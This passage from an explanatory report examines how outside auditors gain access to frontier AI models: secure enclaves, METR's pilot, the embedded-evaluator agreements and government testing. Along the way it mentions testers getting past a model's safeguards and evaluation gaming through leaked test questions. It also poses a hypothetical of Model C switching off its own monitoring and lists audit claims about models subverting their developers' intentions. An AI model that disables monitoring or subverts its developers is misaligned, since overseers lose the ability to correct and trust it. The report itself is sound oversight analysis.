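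Records of real use can contain users' medical questions, passwords and private letters. Training data can also contain personal information, and Bucknall and colleagues note that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR may restrict even a private transfer. This is a good reason not to give auditors raw conversations, but auditors often need only statistics. The UK Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which researchers could request summaries such as counts and averages. A secure part of a computer combined the totals from two sites so that neither side saw the other's figures. The software then added random noise to each result and hid any result below 5.

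The noise followed a Laplace distribution with a privacy parameter, ε, of 1. For a simple count, where each person changes the total by at most one, the chance that the noise exceeds 3 in either direction is

P(|noise| > 3) = e^(−3ε) = e⁻³ ≈ 5%

This hardly affects a count of 2,000, but it matters for a count of 6. Hiding small results could be an even bigger problem for an auditor. If exactly three customers got Model A to write a working attack, the system would usually hide that number, although those three cases might be the most important in the records. Larkfield could solve this by letting the auditor read all conversations in a few serious categories, with the names removed.

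### Export controls and secrecy laws

Sometimes a government limits what a developer can share. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a September 2026 Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure US systems first. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from every organisation outside the United States, although the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A developer also has reason to fear defying the government. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer.

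A binding order can justify closing a model to foreign auditors, whatever the developer prefers. A request is a weaker reason, and the official's explanation supports delaying access but not refusing it permanently. Neither an order nor a request has to stop a domestic auditor from testing the model. If the law allows, an excluded foreign auditor could send its tests to a domestic one and receive the scores.

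A refusal based on secret rules is hard to challenge. De Mooy points out that US export controls have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment have stayed classified. A public threshold for AI models would let an auditor check whether a secrecy rule covered a particular model.

### Staff time and legal exposure

Audits take engineers away from other work. This justifies limiting meetings and asking for notice, but not withholding logs that already exist. An audit can also save a developer trouble. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The testers at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, then built an attack that worked about half the time. Under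 certain circumstances, it could have given an attacker remote control of the systems the agent could reach. OpenAI chose this example to show the value of the partnership, so it may not be typical.

A developer may also worry that an audit will produce evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator. Bucknall and colleagues observe that secrecy about training data can protect developers from copyright claims. Fear of exposing evidence is usually the weakest reason for refusing access, because the developer is liable for what it did whether or not an auditor discovers it. Legal advice is an exception, because in the United States showing a lawyer's advice to an outsider can end its protection in court. Larkfield can reasonably withhold its lawyers' opinion of a failed safety test, but it can still hand over the test results.

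### Comparing the risks

Hurel and colleagues' RUSI paper compares the security risks of different kinds of access, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. The table shows some of their ratings. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a dash means they gave no rating.

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the audit |
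|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

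They conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest overall, while queries and evaluation results are the least risky. Stolen passwords and forgotten accounts make all the other risks worse, so closing an auditor's accounts on time is an easy and valuable precaution.

The authors call their ratings indicative and recognise that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and the project considered private evaluators but not regulators. The ratings also apply to kinds of access and don't measure how much risk an auditor would add. Querying a model is rated "high" for the risk of bypassing safeguards, but Larkfield's customers can already query Model A, so Larkfield couldn't use that rating to justify denying an auditor the same access.

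The paper also assigns developers sole responsibility for every technical control it lists, including multifactor authentication, but evaluators need controls on their own systems too. Its seven risk categories all concern harm to the developer's model or information, and omit the harm a developer could do by learning an auditor's tests.

### Why auditors need privacy too

Bucknall and colleagues define this two-sided problem with sets. Let P be the information each side wants to keep private and R the information each side requires from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem if both of these overlaps contain something:

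P(developer) ∩ R(auditor) and P(auditor) ∩ R(developer)

For example, Larkfield's auditor may need activations that Larkfield wants to keep secret. Larkfield may want to watch the auditor's queries to make sure nobody is copying the model, but the queries would reveal the tests.

A developer that knows the tests can improve a model's score without making the model safer. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised official emissions tests from their speed, steering position and other signals, and ran their emission controls properly only during those tests. An AI developer might not need such a detector, because it usually knows when an outside evaluation is happening and controls the model throughout.

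Test questions can also leak by accident, if logged questions end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. Suppose Model A would give harmful answers to 40 of an auditor's 200 questions, or 20%. If half the questions leak and Larkfield's training teaches the model to refuse them, the auditor will see only about 20 harmful answers, or 10%, even though the model would be just as dangerous when asked anything new.

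Some developers offer not to retain certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it is unclear whether outside evaluators get this option or could check that the developer honours it.

There are reasonable arguments for showing the tests to developers, who know their models best and might improve the tests. After an early audit by ARC, now METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Openness also lets others judge whether the tests are good. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give auditors more information about the model instead, and that an accreditation body could check the auditors' quality. An auditor could also show the developer a few practice questions and keep the rest secret, which would bring some of the benefit of collaboration at little risk.

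### Rooms, devices and small teams

A reading room suits documents like the memo about Model C. The developer puts the document on a computer with no internet connection, and the auditor reads it there without a phone or camera. The two sides agree in advance which details may not leave the room, and the developer checks the auditor's notes only for those details. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material on site to just part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The Hugging Face investigators similarly read transcripts at OpenAI's offices. Nuclear inspectors accept comparable limits, called managed access, in sensitive places.

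Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site evaluation because it gives the developer the most control over its secrets. However, they consider it hard to arrange across borders because governments may suspect foreign evaluators of spying.

If the auditor has to work for longer or elsewhere, the developer can issue a laptop that blocks copying, records activity and stops working on a set date. The auditor should assume that the developer can see everything on the laptop, so it should keep private tests on a separate machine. Auditors also have their own device rules. METR, for example, restricts access to most of its services to approved devices and allows only listed software on its computers.

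Sharing a secret with only a small cleared team limits how many people could leak it. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in private conversations where everyone knows which model it is. They also keep the code for each evaluation in a copy that other colleagues can't open.

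Secrets can easily be revealed by accident. METR's list of possible slips includes a meeting title visible on a screen outside the room, and an employee confirming that METR has no access to one model, which may reveal by elimination which one it does have. METR logs slips and near misses so that staff can learn from them. Confidentiality agreements need limits, and Tlaie and Farrell warn that legal safeguards should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

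### Running the auditor's code remotely

Remote execution lets an auditor study a model's internals without holding the weights. The auditor writes a program, such as a lie-detecting probe, and sends it to the developer. The developer checks that the program won't copy the model, runs it on its own servers and returns the results. To prevent leaks, the developer may return only a score for each answer instead of the activations.

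This could meet Larkfield's objection to sharing Model A's activations. But Larkfield would see the auditor's methods, and the auditor would have to trust Larkfield to run the right program on the right model. The process could also be slow. If an auditor needs 15 rounds of changes and Larkfield takes one working day to review each, the reviews alone take three weeks. Approving harmless changes automatically would save much of that time.

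### Secure enclaves

Until recently, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain, either the auditor had to hand over its questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. Secure enclaves offer a way around this. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running there, which auditors may be able to use to check a model's identity. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe a test that uses both features:

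1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides compare the signed fingerprint with that of the software they expect.
3. If necessary, each side provides a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor uploads the questions and the scoring code.
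5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whomever they have agreed.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys the keys to its memory.

The non-profit OpenMined first tried this approach in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small experiment. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. With everyone on one call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and delivering the results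 took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run.

The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. The pilot therefore showed that the process could work between two organisations, but not that either would trust it with real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not achieve this central aim.

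A second pilot, in 2026, used real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. Google couldn't see the questions or answers, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. AVERI's staff could still read and judge the answers, so they weren't limited to a final score. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that an enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead and that the main obstacle is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

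They also admit that the protection was incomplete. Nobody could inspect all the code, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also provided the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. Enclaves are supposed to protect users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, but here the cloud provider also owned the model under test. An independent verification service would make the arrangement more convincing.

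Model size is another limit. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, each taking one byte, would need 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone, which would require at least 13 such chips. The connections between chips would also need encryption, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. Homomorphic encryption, which performs calculations on data without decrypting it, would avoid the need for an enclave, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for large language models in 2025.

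### What each measure costs

All these measures take time, and most of them also cost the auditor some evidence.

| Measure | Cost in time | What the auditor may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Travel, and note-taking by hand | Its own search tools, advice from colleagues outside, privacy about what it reads |
| Company-issued device | Set-up and security approval | Its own software, the secrecy of anything typed on the device |
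| Small cleared team | Background checks and training | Second opinions, comparisons with other developers' models |
| Remote execution | A review of each new program | Raw activations, secrecy of its methods, proof of what ran |
| Secure enclave | Legal agreements and code review, plus under 5% more computing | The freedom to improvise, and for now the ability to test the largest models |

An auditor can reduce these losses by choosing a protective measure for each item instead of one for the whole audit. At Larkfield, two cleared auditors could read the memo about Model C on site, while others ran private hacking tests on Model A in an enclave. The probes for Model A's activations could run on Larkfield's servers. Larkfield would see how the probes work but not the hacking questions, because it could train Model A to pass the questions more easily than the probes.

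## Agreeing the terms of a voluntary audit

Larkfield and its auditor would have to write these protective measures into a contract. They would also have to agree on which items are in scope, whether the auditor may add to them, who joins the audit team, which employees the team may interview, how long the work lasts, and who pays. The contract should also cover what the auditor may publish, what Larkfield may redact, and what happens if one side withdraws. Where no law requires the audit, Larkfield can refuse any of these terms, and the auditor can only bargain or turn down the work.

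Auditors have little experience negotiating contracts for voluntary audits. In an early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. In 2026 it negotiated access to the internal models of four companies for a single assessment, and later moved six employees into Anthropic's offices.

### METR's pilot with four companies

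METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It is more than 300 pages long, and Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes it as the first independent, cross-industry report of its kind. The process had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning.
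2. Each company answered a questionnaire and supplied other non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, for their information and not for approval.

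METR tied the exercise to a period, 16 February to 16 March, instead of a product launch, and tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

The companies could not veto the public report. This was an improvement for METR, which under earlier agreements had to submit some evaluation reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of participants whether a fifth company joined and then left.

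Silent exits can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 companies join a similar exercise, 6 have a serious problem, and 3 of those 6 leave quietly after reading their private reports. The public report would cover 17 companies and find serious problems at 3, or 18%, although the true figure is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If the auditor could announce that three companies had left, readers would know that the true figure might be higher. A contract could still give nervous companies a chance to try the process by letting any company leave quietly until the auditor shares its first findings, and letting the auditor announce any exit after that.

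The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a specific notice.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its choices. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit and was fairly slow to contest redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, but avoiding comparisons makes it harder to tell which company controls its agents best, which a customer or regulator may want to know. METR stands by its conclusions, and its account of these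 compromises is believable partly because admitting them makes the report look weaker.

### Promises of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access".

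Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. This access would let them check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and look for problems it had missed.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the 29 September agreement with President Trump, is less demanding than Altman's promise. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. Neither description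 mentions employee-like access, so a company could keep its pledge with a much narrower audit than Altman promised.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

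On 15 October, Anthropic said it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that were more cautious than Altman had been. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* summarises them. Under these principles, the two sides should clearly define and agree on what the assessors will evaluate, and access should be proportionate, within legal, security and intellectual-property limits. OpenAI planned assessments of its safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities, and serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

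The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire follow these principles closely. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their terms at length in the newsletter thezvi. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
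- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Evidence could prove each of these claims wrong. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so finding no such evidence would not support the claims for other models or periods.

The table compares four of the autumn agreements with METR's pilot. A dash marks a missing detail.

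| | METR's pilot | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in scope | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, information on internal use | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors can see | Four claims, for agreed models and periods | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Alignment evaluations, with selected models |
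| Room to widen | – | Broad from the start | By agreement with OpenAI | METR sets priorities within the run | Broader follow-on planned for early 2027 |
| Contact with staff | – | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | – | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance |
| Time and team | One-month assessment window | Six people | Six people for four months | – | Six weeks, then about eight more |
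| Payment | No company money | No company money | – | No company money | – |
| Publication | No company veto, but companies could leave silently | No company veto | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | Findings, but no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Narrow categories, which METR may dispute in public | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information |

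Goodfire's agreement is harder to compare with the others because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because an audit should give outsiders grounds to rely on the result. Goodfire does plan to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

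### Scope and time

Anthropic defines METR's access by comparison with a group of its own employees. This saves METR from having to negotiate for each log or document, and lets it follow up on unexpected findings without a new contract. However, it also limits the auditor to what the comparison group can see. If Larkfield's risk team has never had access to Model C, an auditor with the same access won't have it either. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of the systems that the risk team can't open, and consider adding some of them to the agreement.

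Each of OpenAI's agreements starts from a question and gives the assessor the access that both sides think the question requires. METR has considerable freedom within the reinforcement learning run it will examine, and can design its own searches and experiments. But if it finds signs that a problem began in an earlier run, it will presumably have to ask OpenAI for access to that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones. In October, METR had outlined a broad survey of misalignment in which investigators would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, should be broader than METR's earlier exercise, but in November they had not yet agreed on its scope.

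A contract can allow for unexpected findings without giving the auditor unlimited access. Larkfield could let the auditor request access to any model, record or employee that the evidence suggests is relevant, and promise to answer within five working days. Larkfield could still refuse a request, but it would have to give a reason, and the auditor could publish both the refusal and the reason.

Time and staff matter as much as the list of items the auditors may examine. If Apollo's six researchers work full-time for four months, they will have about 520 working days between them. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had 18 between them. They had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, and one later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones.

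Even six people may be too few for a whole company. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way banking regulators place examiners permanently inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that bank supervision has whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

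Six evaluators may be too few to read everything relevant. If Larkfield's staff produced 600 relevant documents a week and each evaluator could read 50 carefully, the team would get through only half, even if it ran no tests of its own. But evaluators don't have to read everything to find a serious problem. With broad access they can choose what to read, while a larger team with a narrow scope can read only what the company has selected. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, another firm in the field, welcomed the arrangement as rare and hoped it would become standard.

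### Choosing the auditors and the people they interview

Companies choose which organizations evaluate them, and sometimes which individuals do the work. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a research team. A developer needs some control over who enters its offices, because one careless or dishonest visitor could leak valuable secrets. But a developer that can reject people for security reasons can also use that power to keep out a well-known critic. A contract could limit the grounds for rejection to failed background checks, conflicts of interest and similar problems, and let the auditor name the replacement.

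Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to Clubic, Anthropic also lists access that extends to model training and safeguards, and the freedom to publish. METR's embedded team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

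Contact with employees is one of the biggest differences between the two companies' agreements. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's researchers have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station's partner NPR that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also pointed out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

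OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list. This helps when an auditor already knows whom to ask for, but less so when an unlisted engineer knows about a problem nobody has mentioned. An engineer who has to approach the auditor through the company may decide not to.

OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Mowshowitz argues that the firings, justified or not, may discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders.

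Apollo also can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But suppose a Larkfield engineer tells an auditor that Model C once switched off its own monitoring. If Larkfield declines to confirm this, the auditor needs the monitoring logs to verify it, and can't publish the claim if they are out of scope. Under terms like Apollo's, the auditor could at least report that Larkfield had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited the conclusions. When a contract restricts the use of interviews, the auditor should therefore insist on access to the records that could confirm what employees say.

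### Who pays

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it says long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic also discussed pilots in which METR and others would use their own money. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic announced the payments and its preference for a different funding system at the same time.

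The payments are in tension with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators be financially independent. Accenture has many other clients and could survive losing this contract, but the managers at Faculty who run the work would still want to keep it. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could hurt that business even if Anthropic paid nothing.

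METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, or donations made by their employees or at their direction. It relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, and also has a technical assistance contract with the EU's AI Office. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. That would pay for more than 100 audits of single systems, even at the highest cost Brundage and colleagues estimate, though METR also has to pay for its research. Donations can fund a lot of auditing, but donors may lose interest, and few evaluators could raise as much.

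Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in larger, well-established industries. Without fair pay, only organisations with generous donors could do this work.

An auditor that refuses a company's money can still depend on it in other ways. METR uses significant amounts of free computing from AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering, and it can't assess their internal models without their cooperation. It took no money from the participants in the pilot, but still made compromises because it needed to maintain relationships. A pooled fund would help more if an independent body both chose the auditors and paid them from the fund. Larkfield would then contribute the same amount whether or not it liked the last report.

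### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. This led to a dispute, which Reuters reported in October 2026. Researchers and evaluators worried that the companies would use such restrictions, and their control over access, to influence the reviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

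Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and they were better for METR than earlier reports had suggested. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

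So far, these terms apply fully only to METR, the one evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, but Anthropic may expand its rights after the review.

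The evaluators with the least access therefore have the least freedom to publish. Protecting secrets doesn't explain why a narrow review should need approval, because an evaluator that has seen fewer secrets usually has fewer to leak. Requiring approval may still make sense as a way to build trust with a new partner, or because details about weapons are especially dangerous, though redactions could protect those details just as well.

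OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because a finding can be both confidential and embarrassing, and an outsider can't easily prove which of these led to the request. Anthropic's list of categories is easier to check, because if Larkfield redacts a paragraph as "customer data", the auditor can see whether it contains any.

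Of the categories on Anthropic's list, model architecture has the weakest case for being withheld, since it can matter to safety. Anthropic excludes it from METR's ordinary access because evaluators may also work for rivals. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details if there is a strong enough reason and the request is approved internally. An auditor who accepts such terms should ask who gives the approval and how long it takes.

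### A broken promise or a first phase

Critics say that OpenAI's November agreements fall far short of Altman's promise. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly, and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the access of an employee rather than being hired for one specific job. Mikita Balesni, another of the three fired employees, said that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was still happening after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

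OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and a spokesperson told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time.

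The critics are right about the wording of the promise, since an employee at OpenAI can read Slack and talk to colleagues without first checking a list. But an assessor can find a serious problem without having everything an employee has, and the November agreements cover unreleased models, checkpoints and training data that outsiders have seldom seen. Mowshowitz agrees that the promise has not been kept, but still considers the four assessments worthwhile and the assessors credible.

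A more serious gap is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz notes. Anthropic lists such checks among the main purposes of embedded evaluation. OpenAI could fill this gap by letting an auditor compare a sample of its release decisions with its published policies, without giving anyone an employee's full access.

Later agreements will show whether this was a first phase, as OpenAI says. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week assessment with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions. If that happens on time and METR gets the broader monitoring assessment, the programme will have expanded as OpenAI said it would. The critics will have a much stronger case if the second round has the same scope as the first.

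### Testing by governments

Governments began testing frontier models under voluntary agreements before embedded evaluators existed. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation by US, UK AI Safety* reports that the model completed 90% of the non-expert hacking tasks and 36% of the harder apprentice-level ones. The testers also got past its safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. They published these results, although some were unflattering.

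The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI says it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes. In 2025, the British institute had much more access than a customer would. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institute could use prototypes and versions of models with some protections removed, read internal policies and see the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Its staff met with OpenAI's staff every week and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing how it enforced its policies, retraining models and making engineering fixes.

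Government testers don't need a company's fees, and they may have classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack. But under a voluntary agreement they still depend on the company's cooperation, and they answer to their own government. The White House's request to withhold new models from the British institute shows that politics can restrict a tester's access even when a company is willing to grant it.

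The public may also learn less from government tests than from private ones. The White House has not published the framework for its current voluntary testing, so outsiders can't check which models it covers or what the testers may demand. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests that involve weapons, but a government could still publish which models it tested, how long each test lasted and the general subjects without helping anyone build a weapon.

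### Whether the examined company controls the result

One argument for voluntary audits is that they can start quickly. METR's team began work at Anthropic within 33 days of Amodei's essay, and OpenAI signed its four agreements within 65 days of Altman's promise. The audits that Illinois requires won't start until 2028, and a developer could release several new models before then.

Voluntary work can also build the trust that deeper access requires. METR's list of its publications shows how this happened at Anthropic. METR reviewed one of the company's risk reports in October 2025, spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring in early 2026, and reviewed more of its reports before receiving employee-like access that October. This gave Anthropic time to see that METR could protect secrets and produce useful findings. Trust matters because a law can compel a company to open a database much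 more easily than it can compel engineers to explain which records matter.

The third advantage is that different agreements could act as rough experiments, since nobody yet knows which terms work best. If METR learns about serious problems at Anthropic through informal conversations, for example, OpenAI's approved lists will look like a mistake. People outside an agreement can learn much from it only if the parties publish its terms and say where those terms hindered the audit. OpenAI has published the protocols for its embedded assessors and, earlier, information about the confidentiality and publication terms it uses with outside testers.

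In a voluntary audit, the company chooses the auditor, agrees to the questions, supplies the evidence and decides whether to invite the auditor back. The main objection is that this lets the company control the result. Companies have less control over auditors' conclusions than this objection implies. METR published weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both Anthropic and OpenAI, and NPR reports that an outside report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development alarmed some people in the field.

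The objection is much stronger when applied to which questions auditors get to ask. Both companies had agreed to the tests of their monitoring. A company that suspects it has broken its own safety policy can decline to have anyone check, and an auditor's honesty and editorial freedom don't help if the auditor never gets to ask. So although voluntary audits are a good way to find problems that a company wants to know about, they are a poor way to rule out problems it wants to hide.

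Better terms can reduce this weakness. An auditor who may publish refused requests and announce a company's withdrawal can at least show the public where the company used its control. But the company still has to accept those terms, and the recent concessions came under unusual pressure. Anthropic announced METR's terms in the same week as the Reuters report on the publication dispute. OpenAI announced its agreements in a week when California sued it over the Hugging Face breach and dozens of other incidents, according to ITPro. If the pressure fades, either company could offer worse terms next time. That is a good reason for legislators to require a minimum level of access, as several bills would, while these agreements are still in force.

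## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

Even if a contract gives an auditor generous access, customers may not be using the model that the auditor tested. A developer can copy, alter or replace a model in minutes without changing the name that customers see.

The software around the weights can also vary from one request to the next. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that two people who choose the same model name may get different systems if they live in different countries or ask at different times.

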